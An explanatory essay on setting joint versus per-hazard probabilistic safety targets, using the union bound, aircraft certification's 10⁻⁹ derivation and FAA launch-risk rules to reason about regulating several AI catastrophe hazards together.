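# Setting joint probabilistic safety targets across many distinct AI hazards

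## How a joint limit differs from separate limits

A probabilistic safety target is a ceiling on the chance that an activity causes a stated harm within a stated period. Regulators of aircraft, rocket launches and nuclear reactors use such ceilings, and some researchers want one for advanced AI. Almost any activity worth regulating like this can go wrong in more than one way. Whoever writes the target must therefore decide whether the ceiling applies to each kind of failure separately or to the chance that any of them happens, because the same number means something quite different in each case.

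Suppose a regulator wants at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe from advanced AI over some period, and lists five hazards (distinct ways in which serious harm could come about): a biological attack planned with AI help, a chemical attack planned with AI help, a cyberattack that takes down power grids, a war that starts through an automated military system, and loss of control of an AI system. This regulator wants a *joint limit*, a cap on the probability that at least one hazard on the list causes the stated harm. Telling developers to keep the chance of a biological catastrophe under 1%, the chance of a chemical catastrophe under 1%, and so on would instead set five *per-hazard limits*, each a cap on the probability of one hazard alone.

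In symbols, let Aᵢ be the event that hazard i causes the stated harm during the period, and let pᵢ be its probability. A joint limit of ε requires

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or A₅) ≤ ε,

where "or" allows for more than one. Per-hazard limits require

p₁ ≤ ε₁, p₂ ≤ ε₂, …, p₅ ≤ ε₅.

Meeting the joint limit keeps the probability of each hazard below ε, since no one hazard can be more likely than "at least one of the five". The converse is false, because five hazards can each have a probability below 1% while the probability of at least one is well above 1%.

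### How far apart the two can be

The link between the two kinds of limit is a short inequality. Let N be the number of listed catastrophes that actually happen. If none happens, N is 0, and otherwise N is at least 1. So the probability that N is at least 1 cannot exceed the average value of N, which mathematicians write E[N]. Each hazard adds 1 to N with probability pᵢ, so that average is just the sum of the probabilities:

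P(at least one) = P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

The probability of at least one catastrophe is at most the sum of the probabilities for each hazard. This is the union bound, also known as Boole's or Bonferroni's inequality, and it holds however the hazards relate to each other. The sum exceeds the true probability by the expected number of catastrophes beyond the first, since an outcome with three catastrophes counts three times in the sum but should count only once.

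There is a floor as well as a ceiling. The total is at least as large as the largest single pᵢ, and it equals that when the less likely hazards strike only in cases where the likeliest one does too. It reaches the sum when no two hazards ever strike together. In between lies the case of independence, where the occurrence of some hazards has no bearing on the chance of the others. The chance of escaping all of them is then the product of the chances of escaping each, so

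P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

For the regulator's five hazards, the possibilities come out as follows.

| How the hazards relate | Total if each is at 1% | Total if each is at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever strike together | 5% | 1% |
| Independent | 4.9% | 0.996% |
| All five always strike together | 1% | 0.2% |

The middle column shows the total risk permitted by a regulator who sets five separate limits of 1%. That total can be anywhere from 1% to 5%, depending on how the hazards are correlated, and is about 4.9% if they are independent. If the regulator thought "1% for everything" meant a 1% chance of catastrophe, the rules allow nearly five times that under independence.

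Per-hazard limits also depend on how the list divides the hazards. Splitting biological attacks into attacks with viruses and attacks with bacteria, each with its own 1% limit, raises the permitted total from 5% to 6% even though the hazards themselves haven't changed. A developer who wants more room therefore has a reason to argue for a finer list. Under a joint limit, the developer would gain nothing from a finer list, because "at least one of the six" is the same event as "at least one of the five".

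The right-hand column starts with a joint limit and derives separate ones. A *Bonferroni allocation* gives each hazard a share of the joint limit. The shares add up to no more than the whole, so the union bound guarantees that the joint limit is met. The simplest allocation is the *equal split*, here 1% divided by five, or 0.2% each. If the hazards are independent, the total risk is 0.996%, just under the limit, and a regulator who knew they were independent could raise each share only to 0.2008%. But if the five always occur together, the total risk is 0.2%, and the separate limits are five times stricter than the joint limit requires. With n hazards, each using its full share, an equal split can be up to n times too strict.

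When independent hazards have small probabilities, the sum of those probabilities is close to the probability that at least one hazard occurs. The two differ more when the probabilities are larger. For ten independent hazards at 10% each, the sum is 100%, but the probability that at least one occurs is about 65%.

### Where the distinction comes from

The vocabulary comes from chance-constrained programming, a branch of optimisation that looks for the best plan among those that meet certain requirements with at least a stated probability. Its first problem, studied in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958), was how to schedule heating oil production when demand depends on the weather. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) recounts how the idea arose from work for Standard Oil of New Jersey.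 A first model treated the weather as an opponent in a game, which meant planning against a "clairvoyant malevolence" that weather does not have. The company's policy was to supply all demand, but some weather would produce more demand than its resources could meet, and the team found that this had already happened several times. So they rewrote the policy as a rule that was to hold almost all the time.

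Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, set out the general method. When a plan has to meet several requirements, each can have its own probability limit, called an individual chance constraint (in the AI example, the per-hazard limit). Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, instead limited the joint probability of meeting all the requirements. For one class of problems with independent random quantities, they found an equivalent problem with no randomness. *A Class of Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Programming Models with Joint Constraints* later extended this result. Independence helps because the chance of meeting every requirement is then the product of the individual chances, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Each requirement therefore uses up a definite amount of a fixed total, without any need for the union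 bound.

Without independence, the joint probability is often very hard to compute, which is a large part of why people divide the joint limit into separate ones. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, recommended the equal split as the simplest way to set the shares. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, a review aimed at electricity grids, observe that most people use it. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) still uses it for a comparison method, and notes that the bound ignores dependence.

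### Two ways of being too strict

In this literature, conservatism means being stricter than the joint limit requires, and so giving up benefits or spending more on safeguards than necessary. Geng and Xie say that splitting a joint limit is likely to be conservative when the requirements are correlated or when the shares are badly chosen. Crespo, Stanford and Alexandrov (2025), in *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design*, give the same two causes in a study of aircraft wings. The causes have different remedies, though they are easy to confuse.

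The case of five hazards that always strike together shows how separate limits can be too strict because they ignore overlap. They can also be too strict because the shares are badly set, whether or not the hazards overlap. Suppose a developer's five hazards stand at 0.6%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.05%. These add up to 0.9%, so the developer meets a 1% joint limit however the hazards relate. But under an equal split, which allows 0.2% per hazard, the developer fails because of the first hazard. To comply, it must cut that hazard by two thirds, perhaps at great expense, even though the other four leave half a percentage point of permitted risk unused. Unequal shares would fix this if someone could work out what they should be.

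Unequal shares do not correct for overlap. Geng and Xie report an earlier result that splitting can remain conservative even with independent requirements and the best possible shares. For rare and independent hazards, this excess caution is tiny (the 0.004 of a percentage point between 0.996% and 1%). The loss can be much larger when the probabilities are uncertain. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022), in *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, studied plans that must be safe under every probability distribution within a set distance of the historical data. They showed that a plan built on a Bonferroni allocation can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. There, the split makes the planner guard against the worst distribution for each requirement separately, even though there may be no single distribution that is worst for all of them.

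The regulator can also avoid splitting the joint limit. Several requirements all hold exactly when the one closest to failing holds, so a joint limit on all of them is the same as a single limit on the worst. Crespo and colleagues point out that this conversion adds no conservatism. The regulator could treat "any of the five catastrophes" as one event and estimate its probability directly. But Crespo and colleagues chose separate limits for their own method, partly because these are simpler to implement and partly because different requirements may deserve different levels of protection. Both reasons seem to apply to AI. To make a direct estimate, someone would have to judge pandemics, power grids and loss of control together, and a breach of the single limit would not by itself show which safeguards to improve.

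How much a conservative method sacrifices depends on the case. Nemirovski and Shapiro tested one on a toy investment problem with 64 risky assets and cash, seeking the highest profit that the portfolio would miss with probability at most 5%. The method was conservative because it overestimated a single probability, not because it split a joint limit, but the example shows how much profit can be lost by leaving allowed risk unused. The method promised a profit of 5.86%, and the portfolio missed that figure in only 0.2% of 10,000 simulated runs. When they loosened the nominal limit from 5% to 30%, using simulation to check that the actual risk still met the 5% limit, the promised profit rose to 6.89%, against an upper bound of 7.99% for any portfolio. This correction relied on a model that they could trust and run 10,000 times. AI regulators have no such model of catastrophe, so they would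 have to accept the extra conservatism or argue about how large it is.

### Common causes

Hazards overlap mostly because they have common causes, which are single failures or conditions that make several hazards more likely at once. For example, thieves might copy a model and remove its safeguards, or a developer under commercial pressure might cut short every kind of testing.

Suppose all five sets of safeguards depend on one monitoring system, which has a 1% chance of having a serious flaw. Each hazard has a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe if the flaw is present and about a 0.5% chance if it is not. Apart from the flaw, the hazards are independent. Each hazard's overall probability of catastrophe is then about 1%, half of it from the flaw and half from everything else. The sum is 5%, as before, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 3.4%. This is because the flaw,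 if present, would probably lead to two or three catastrophes, and the sum counts each of them, even though one is enough to break the limit.

Common causes lower the total probability only if the individual probabilities stay fixed. In practice, an analyst who overlooks a common cause gets the individual probabilities wrong too. Someone who did not know about the monitoring flaw would put each hazard at about 0.5% and the sum at about 2.5%. The true total, 3.4%, is higher than that supposedly cautious sum. The union bound protects against ignorance of how the hazards are related, but not against individual probabilities that are too low.

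Within a single hazard, dependence has the opposite effect. Suppose an attack succeeds only if two safeguards both fail, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If one flaw always defeats both, it succeeds once in 100. So when failures tend to occur together, assuming independence across hazards overstates the danger. The much more worrying error is to assume independence among the safeguards within a hazard, which understates the danger, here by a factor of 100.

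### Expected harm adds up exactly

Some of these difficulties disappear if the regulator limits expected harm, which is the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm. Suppose each of the five hazards has a 1% chance of striking and would kill a million people, different people in each case. Each contributes 10,000 expected deaths, for a total of 50,000. The total is the same whether the five never strike together, which gives a 5% chance of a million deaths, or always do, which gives a 1% chance of five million. This is because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whatever the dependence. The proof of the union bound used the same fact about N. The probability that at least one hazard strikes does depend on whether they strike together. It is 5% in the first case and 1% in the second, because hazards that strike together are counted only once.

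The sum is exact only if the harms are additive. If most of the people a second catastrophe would kill have already died in the first, adding the two death tolls counts those people twice.

An expected-harm limit treats a 5% chance of a million deaths and a 1% chance of five million as equally bad, whereas a joint limit treats the second as five times safer. Someone who fears the largest disasters most will object to both rankings. Joint limits can also take other forms. Ovalle, Mazzadi and colleagues (2025), in *Event Constrained Programming*, note that the classical joint limit requires every condition to hold at once, and they let the planner specify other combinations, such as serving some required subset of customers. A regulator could similarly add a second, much lower cap on the chance of two or more catastrophes.

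### What a limit has to specify

A limit of "at most 1%" must also specify which harm it covers, how severe that harm must be, over what period, and whose activity counts. Lowering the severity threshold from a million deaths to a thousand includes many more outcomes, which raises every pᵢ. A 1% chance each year, independent from year to year, amounts to 9.6% over a decade. A cap on one model or one developer does not by itself cap the combined risk from all developers.

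For a joint limit, the probabilities of all the hazards have to cover the same period and the same set of AI systems. Adding the annual probability of a biological attack using one company's model to the ten-year probability of loss of control anywhere in the world does not give the probability of anything the regulator wanted to limit.

The regulator wanted at most a 1% chance of *any* catastrophe from AI, but a joint limit over five hazards covers only those five. The regulator could reserve part of the 1% for unlisted hazards. With 0.2% in reserve, an equal split leaves 0.16% for each of the five. Judging whether 0.2% is enough is harder, because it requires estimating the probability of hazards that no one has yet described.

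## How aircraft certification divides one target equally among 100 failures

Regulators of large airliners have used an equal split for about half a century. They set limits on *failure conditions*, which are effects on the aircraft or on people, such as the loss of all cockpit instruments, whatever faults or errors cause them. Any failure condition that could destroy an aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean roughly one occurrence per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This limit applies to each such condition separately, but regulators first derived it by dividing a joint limit equally among them.

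### From one in a million to one in a billion

The derivation appears in an appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular in which the US Federal Aviation Administration describes ways for manufacturers to comply with its rule on aircraft systems. It goes back to the Concorde standard of the 1960s. British regulators put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that 10% of such accidents resulted from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. They reasoned that these hazards should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours:

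10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

This was a joint limit on all catastrophic failure conditions together, and the Concorde standard set no separate number for each. But to check it, someone had to analyse every hazard and combine the results, which the regulators came to see as onerous and not very practical. So they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

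10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982.

Two of the three inputs are rough estimates, and the count of 100 is close to a guess. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's specifications for large aeroplanes, gives the same derivation and acknowledges that regulators chose the count "arbitrarily". Regulators based the total on past performance so that new designs would do no worse than old ones. They did not decide afresh how much risk passengers should accept.

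Even people who work with the assumed number of failure conditions can be unsure where it came from. In a mailing-list discussion of system safety, *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, one participant recalled an assumption of perhaps 10 and did not know whether anyone had written it down. Another replied with a page from *Systematic Safety*, a 1982 book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye, which assumes "as many as 100". That wording, like the FAA's "no more than", makes 100 a maximum, so by the union bound, fail conditions that each stay within their share also stay within the total target. EASA's wording, "about one hundred", makes the total only approximate.

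### If there are 300

Suppose an aircraft has 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Every condition complies, but together they total 3 × 10⁻⁷, or one catastrophic failure per 3.3 million flight hours. This is three times the overall target of 10⁻⁷ that the limit was meant to ensure. To meet that target, regulators would have to lower the limit for each condition to about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. An aircraft with only 30 conditions at the original limit would total 3 × 10⁻⁸, so the limit would be stricter than necessary.

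The FAA can also accept a calculated probability up to three times the nominal limit as still "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, because data on how often components fail are imprecise. Three hundred conditions at 3 × 10⁻⁹ each would add up to 9 × 10⁻⁷, which is nearly the rate of severe accidents from all causes that the British regulators started with.

An aircraft with more than 100 failure conditions can still meet the total target. For example, 300 conditions would meet it if their probabilities averaged a third of the limit for each one. Checking this requires adding up the probabilities, but the rule contains only the separate limits.

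The gap between separate and joint limits also shows up over the life of a fleet. The FAA describes an extremely improbable failure condition as one that nobody expects to occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of a given type. If a type has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, the fleet flies 75 million hours. A single condition at its limit has about a 7% chance of occurring in that time, which roughly fits the FAA's description. But with 100 such conditions, the expected number of catastrophic failures is 7.5, and with 300 it is 22.5.

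The FAA's aim was that such a condition should not occur on any large airliner covered by the standard, but it judges each application for a new type separately. Ten types of the size just described would together have ten times as many expected failures as one.

### Severity decides the limit

Failures with milder effects may happen more often. The FAA sorts them into classes, each with its own maximum probability.

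| Class | Typical effects | Maximum average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 10⁻³ (for reference; no calculation needed) |
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Greatly reduced safety margins, an overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ |
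| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

Each step down the table cuts the permitted probability by a factor of 100, so a mistake about the class matters far more than most mistakes about the probability. If a manufacturer wrongly rates one catastrophic condition as hazardous, that condition is allowed a probability of 10⁻⁷, which is the intended total for all catastrophic conditions on the aircraft. If it wrongly rates the condition as major, the limit is 10⁻⁵, or 100 times the intended total. The manufacturer may also examine the condition less closely, because engineering judgement and a good service history can be enough for a major condition, while a catastrophic one usually needs a detailed quantitative analysis.

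Such mistakes are possible because classification depends partly on judgements about pilots. A condition may belong in a less severe class if the crew can recognise it and respond in time. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors, so analysts may assume the crew will respond correctly if the warnings are recognisable and the workload is not excessive. However, the FAA tells manufacturers to consider what would happen if the crew acted late or not at all. As Congress instructed in a 2020 law, the 2024 circular also emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times.

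Regulators have disagreed about where the catastrophic class should begin. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that the circular explains, reports that Canada's regulator wanted to classify a failure condition as catastrophic if it caused any death. The FAA refused, mainly to stay consistent with established practice and with Europe. The probability limit for a failure that kills one passenger can therefore be 100 times the limit for one that kills two. The limit does not tighten beyond two deaths, so a failure that would kill 300 people has the same 10⁻⁹ limit as one that would kill a handful.

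### Why a low probability is not enough

The rule also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophic condition, even if the condition meets its probability target. A manufacturer must assume that any one component can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and design the aircraft to survive. There is a narrow exception for failures so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would dismiss them, but the FAA does not let manufacturers use probabilities to argue that a failure qualifies.

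This protects against underestimates of the individual probabilities, which the union bound cannot do. No one can directly test a claim of one failure per billion hours, since a single component would have to run for about 114,000 years. If a catastrophe requires two failures, each can be much more common. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present a thousandth of the time, and a second failure that would make it catastrophic occurs once per million flight hours. Multiplying 10⁻³ by 10⁻⁶ gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A manufacturer has a realistic chance of checking both of the larger figures against tests and service records.

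The FAA was also writing a related requirement for systems that affect the loads on an aircraft's structure. Some manufacturers, including Bombardier and Airbus, wanted it to exclude single failures that they could show to be extremely improbable. Boeing thought it should cover single failures whatever their probability. The FAA agreed with Boeing because it thought the exclusion would reduce safety.

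Failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the failures are independent, and the circular requires the manufacturer to prove that they are. Any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent counts as a "single failure". For example, if one fire could burn through both of an aircraft's hydraulic lines, losing both counts as a single failure and so must not be catastrophic. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warn that analysts often assume independence because it simplifies their work, and that the consequences can be severe.

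Manufacturers look for common causes in three ways to support their claim that failures are independent. They check what is installed close together in each part of the aircraft, and they trace the effects of outside events such as bird strikes, burst tyres and lightning. They also look for shared errors in design, manufacturing and maintenance, which can make two identical backups fail at once.

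The FAA accepts a series of separate assessments when systems have few and simple connections. But modern electronics and flight controls are much more integrated than they were in 1970, when the agency set its original criteria. One sensor may feed several systems, and several failures that are each minor or major can be catastrophic together. An analyst who assesses each system separately may never list that combination, so it has no probability limit and the sum of the listed probabilities is too low. For complex systems, the FAA therefore recommends starting from the functions of the whole aircraft and working down.

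Complex systems may also have too many states to test exhaustively. Manufacturers then rely on *development assurance*, a set of planned checks on requirements, design and implementation that becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences get worse. These checks can give good reason for confidence, but they do not produce a failure rate to add to a total.

### Why regulators kept the number

EASA's current guidance still assumes 100 catastrophic failure conditions, a number regulators chose for older aircraft. The number is labelled arbitrary both there and in *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an earlier European text. Neither the FAA's account nor EASA's includes a count for a modern airliner. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply the same 10⁻⁹ to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas. These aircraft may have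 far fewer than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, or more, and the derivation gives no reason to expect 100. The federation points out that manufacturers can now use large amounts of live operating data to keep re-examining their assumptions.

Regulators keep separate limits because, as EASA explains, no one can tell whether an aircraft meets the total until someone has numerically analysed all its systems together. With a fixed share, the engineers responsible for the landing gear can finish their work without waiting for the autopilot results.

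The FAA says it has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed with them, along with fail-safe methods and engineering judgement, have proved acceptably safe in service. It also says that the values are not goals or expectations for accident rates, and that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

The safety record is good evidence for the method as a whole, but much weaker evidence for the assumed count of 100 failure conditions. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions would also have a good record if most of them were well below their probability limits. The ban on catastrophic single failures may protect passengers more than the division by 100 does.

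### What AI regulators would lack

An AI regulator could easily divide a target the same way, but it would have no accident rate to base the target on. The British regulators could look at past crashes and estimate what share involved aircraft systems. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so the total would have to come from a judgement about how much risk is tolerable. The regulator also couldn't count on experience to correct the number later, because even if the risk of catastrophe were 5% a year, independently from year to year, there would be about a 60% chance of getting through a decade without one.

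Hazards are also harder to list for a general-purpose AI model than for an airliner. An airliner's functions are largely settled before it carries passengers, and its manufacturer can go through them one by one and ask what happens if each is lost or goes wrong. This laborious process can still miss failure conditions, and the National Academies suggest that linking manufacturers' failure analyses with models of risk in service could help find them. But people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose AI model after its release, and some of the dangerous ones may not be on anyone's list.

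Aviation's numbers also don't cover deliberate harm, because the FAA and EASA both exclude sabotage from the outside events that manufacturers must consider under these rules. In the earlier example of five AI hazards, the biological attack, the chemical attack and the cyberattack are all deliberate. An attacker can search for the weakest safeguard and reuse a method that gets past it, so a failure rate measured in ordinary use is weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed.

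New aircraft systems can also lack data. The FAA then expects extra caution in the analysis or design, which manufacturers may relax once they have enough experience in service. This works for parts that fail often enough to measure while backups keep the aircraft safe. It could also work for some AI safeguards, such as a filter that developers can test thousands of times a day, but not for estimating how likely the catastrophe itself is.

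The FAA does not require a probability where it finds one impractical to calculate. It exempts jammed flight controls from the numerical limits and covers them with a separate rule. It also exempts some evacuation equipment, because too many different circumstances can lead to an evacuation, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. An AI regulator could likewise require specific safeguards for some hazards, whatever their estimated probability. Those hazards would then be left out of the calculated total.

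## How US launch rules replaced three limits with one total

The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches, and it used to set a separate limit for each of three hazards to the public: falling debris, toxic release (such as a cloud of leaked propellant), and far-field blast overpressure (a pressure wave from an explosion that can shatter distant windows). Each hazard could cause at most 30 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties per launch, or 30 per million launches, where a casualty is a death or serious injury. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with a single limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴, or 100 per million launches, for all three hazards together.

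Both rules limit expected harm, so analysts can simply add the figures for the three hazards, after correcting for anyone counted twice.

### Why the FAA began with separate limits

In 1999 the FAA adopted the Air Force's limit of 30 per million for debris, and in 2000 it proposed the same limit for the total from all three hazards. Launch companies objected that debris alone could reach or pass 30 on routes over Africa or Europe. The FAA's revised proposal, *Licensing and Safety Requirements for Launch* (2002), instead set a separate limit of 30 for each hazard, and this became the rule in 2006.

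The agency still thought a total would be ideal, but saw practical obstacles. Analysts used a different model for each hazard, with different cautious assumptions. If they did not know where people would be, they would assume everyone was indoors when estimating blast injuries, because of flying glass, but that at least some people were outdoors when estimating toxic injuries. Adding the two results would treat some people as both indoors and outdoors at the same time. Casualties also differed in severity, since a larger share of those from debris would be deaths.

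The FAA considered a higher total but had no historical data to justify a particular number. It also considered combining a total with a cap on each hazard, but saw no significant benefit. The choice seemed unlikely to matter much, because most of a launch's risk tends to come from one hazard. The agency therefore expected most launches to stay near a total of 30 per million, although the three limits together allowed 90.

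### Pooling and a higher total

In its later proposal to change the rule (Federal Register, 2014), the FAA pointed out that the separate limits could block a launch with a lower total risk than one they allowed. A launch with 30 expected casualties per million from each hazard, or 90 in all, could go ahead, but one with 31 from debris and none from the other hazards could not, although its total was about a third as high. The AI developer that failed an equal split in the earlier example had the same problem.

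Pooling the three limits solves this, because debris risk can take up whatever the other hazards leave unused. But the 2016 rule also raised the total from 90 per million, the sum of the old limits, to a nominal 100. The FAA states the new limit to only one significant digit, and operators round their results to match. A result of 149 per million (1.49 × 10⁻⁴) rounds to 1 × 10⁻⁴ and complies, while 151 rounds to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and fails. In practice, the permitted total rose from 90 to 149, and most of that increase came from rounding.

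Pooling the three limits helps only launches whose risk is spread unevenly across the hazards. If all of a launch's risk comes from debris, pooling alone would have raised its limit from 30 to 90, and the higher total raised it further, to 149. If the risk is spread evenly, the launch gains only from the higher total. The table compares the old rule, the 2016 rule and a hypothetical rule that pools the limits without raising the total.

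| Launch | Expected casualties per million launches | Three limits of 30 | Pooled total of 90 | 2016 rule (up to 149) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA example, equal hazards | 90 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| FAA example, debris only | 31 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Falcon 9 with returning stage, 2015 | 86 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| SpaceX launch to the space station, 2012 | 98 to 131 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

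Both SpaceX launches needed waivers under the old rule. In 2012 the risk from debris alone was 98 to 121 per million, so combining the three limits without raising their total would not have been enough to avoid a waiver.

Pooling the limits can increase the actual risk even if their total stays the same. When one hazard dominates, as the FAA expected in most cases, separate limits hold the launch to little more than 30 per million. A pooled limit of 90 lets the same launch carry almost three times as much risk.

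### The Falcon 9 waiver

In December 2015 SpaceX planned to launch ORBCOMM satellites on a Falcon 9 rocket and fly the first stage back to Cape Canaveral, the first planned return to the launch site by an orbital rocket of this class. According to the FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* (2016), the Air Force first estimated 118 expected casualties per million launches, assuming daytime crowds and the worst December weather on file. Evacuating visitors, press and non-essential staff would cut this to 86. Of those 86, about 76 came from the ascent and fly-back (nearly all from the fly-back), 7 from flying over Europe, and less than 3 from dropping the upper stage into the southern Pacific.

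Nearly all of this risk came from debris, so the debris risk was close to three times its limit of 30. Yet the total was lower than the 90 that the same rule allowed for a launch with risk spread evenly across the three hazards. The FAA granted the waiver on condition that the total stayed within 100 and that toxic release and blast each stayed within 30. In 2002 it had declined to adopt a similar combination of a total and separate caps.

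Under the 2016 rule, even the original 118 would round down to 1 × 10⁻⁴ and comply. The Air Force's limit of 100 would still have applied at Cape Canaveral, but the FAA's total would no longer have required the evacuation. Without rounding, a pooled limit of 90 or 100 would still have required SpaceX to reduce the risk.

### What the separate limits cost

By 2014 the FAA had waived its limits on total public risk for every commercial mission to the International Space Station. In the 2016 rule it forecast that companies would need another 38 waivers over the next ten years if the limits stayed the same. Each waiver would cost a company about $137,000 to $195,000 in engineering time and the agency about $81,000 to $244,000 in staff time. Avoiding all 38 would save them between $8.3 million and $16.7 million together.

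This estimate counts only the paperwork cost of separate limits. The FAA also expected fewer delayed and cancelled launches, but lacked the data to put a dollar value on them. The estimate also leaves out what companies spent to stay under a separate limit when their total was already low. On the other hand, some of the 38 waivers might have been necessary even with pooled limits if the total had stayed at 90, and the FAA did not say how many. The figures are also rough, since the 2014 proposal had put the savings at only about $0.3 million to $1 million.

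### How well the evidence supports the new total

In 2010, the Air Force adopted a total limit of 100 per million for the three hazards, after more than 5,000 launches under the limit of 30 per million. NASA made the same change that year after about 129 launches. These were the FAA's main precedents, and the agency said they supplied the historical data it had lacked in 2002.

It also had an answer to its earlier worry about adding different kinds of injuries. All three estimates count injuries ranked "serious" or worse on a standard medical scale, whatever the cause. This makes the numbers easy to add but gives a serious injury the same weight as a death. Debris casualties are more likely to be deaths, so an operator who uses spare allowance for toxic risk on debris risk can increase expected deaths without changing expected casualties. An AI regulator who pooled expected harm from cyberattacks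 and pandemics would also have to choose a common unit, and that choice would determine how much of one risk a developer could trade for the other.

The safety record provides little evidence about whether 100 is the right number. At 30 per million, 5,000 launches would be expected to cause 0.15 casualties, so a record with no casualties would be unsurprising even if the true risk were several times higher. ACTA, a company that analyses launch risk, objected that the success of a few missions under waivers was statistically irrelevant. The FAA replied that it was not relying on those successes. By law it may regulate only as far as safety requires, and two experienced agencies had concluded that the data did not justify a stricter limit. The new total is therefore based more on these agencies' judgement than on a measured casualty rate.

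No commenter opposed pooling, but several disputed the number. Blue Origin wanted 1,000 per million, because government launch sites had sometimes accepted that much risk for non-commercial reentries. It also argued that frequent waivers leave companies unsure of the real limit. The FAA refused, partly because it thinks an ordinary limit should be stricter than what may be acceptable in unusual circumstances.

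ACTA accepted a limit of around 100 but objected to the rounding, which in effect allowed 50% more risk than the Air Force and NASA did. The FAA answered that risk estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 100 and 149 to be meaningful. For example, the Delta II rocket had failed 9 times in 227 launches, yet valid methods gave estimates of its chance of failure on one mission from under 2% to over 4%.

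That uncertainty is a good reason to distrust the second digit, but it doesn't justify rounding in the operator's favour, because the true risk may be higher than the estimate as well as lower. The rule also still has a sharp boundary, now between 149 and 151 per million. ACTA suggested a limit of 9 × 10⁻⁵, which also has one significant digit and would have admitted launches only up to 95 per million. The FAA thought this implied more precision than the estimates had.

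### Separate budgets for launch and reentry

The 2016 rule set one limit for all hazards combined but applied it separately to launch and reentry. Previously, for a vehicle returning from orbit, debris from launch and reentry together could cause at most 30 expected casualties per million missions. The FAA had refused to set a separate limit of 30 for each phase because that would allow a total of 60. In 2010, it granted a waiver for a planned SpaceX mission with a total of 47, in which launch and reentry were each below 30. Since 2016, each phase has had its own limit of 100 per million (1 × 10⁻⁴), so a mission with both can reach 200, or 298 with rounding.

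The FAA argued in the Federal Register that reentry is a separate decision from launch. The operator checks the vehicle in orbit before bringing it down, can choose the reentry path after launch, and might not be the company that launched it. Launch and reentry also generally endanger different people. Under the combined limit, a rocket carrying a returning capsule had to meet a stricter standard than the same rocket carrying a satellite. Suborbital flights still have a single limit for launch and reentry together, because the vehicle comes down within minutes and nobody makes a new decision in between.

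These are sensible reasons to assess the phases separately, but dividing a mission into more parts with their own budgets still raises the total risk allowed, just as a finer list of hazards does under per-hazard limits. Separate budgets can also leave out some risks. ACTA pointed out that neither budget covers a vehicle that fails its check in orbit and eventually falls to Earth uncontrolled. The FAA agreed, and explained that the law lets it license only deliberate reentries.

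### Risk to one person

Even when the total risk is low, a few people near the launch site can face a high risk, so the FAA also limits the chance that any one member of the public becomes a casualty. In 2016 this limit depended on the vehicle. For expendable rockets it was one in a million per launch for each of the three hazards, or up to three in a million in total. For reusable and reentry vehicles it was one in a million for the entire mission. ACTA called this inconsistent, but the FAA said it had too little data to justify a change, which was also outside the scope of the rule.

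Part 450, the set of launch and reentry rules in force since March 2021, removed the inconsistency. Its current text, in the eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, sets a limit of one in a million for the three hazards together, applied separately to each launch and each reentry. For expendable rockets, this is up to three times stricter than before. But a person exposed to both phases of one mission can now face a risk of up to two in a million. Part 450 keeps the total of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the general public and sets a separate limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for people working at neighbouring operations.

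### Proposals to change the limits

An executive order of August 2025 told the Secretary of Transportation to reconsider part 450. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2026) responded to wider complaints about the rules by urging the FAA to consider higher limits. Adding a source of risk to a fixed total leaves less for the existing sources, and the committee, a group from industry and government, objected that part 450 had added the risk to ships outside the launch and landing areas without raising the total.

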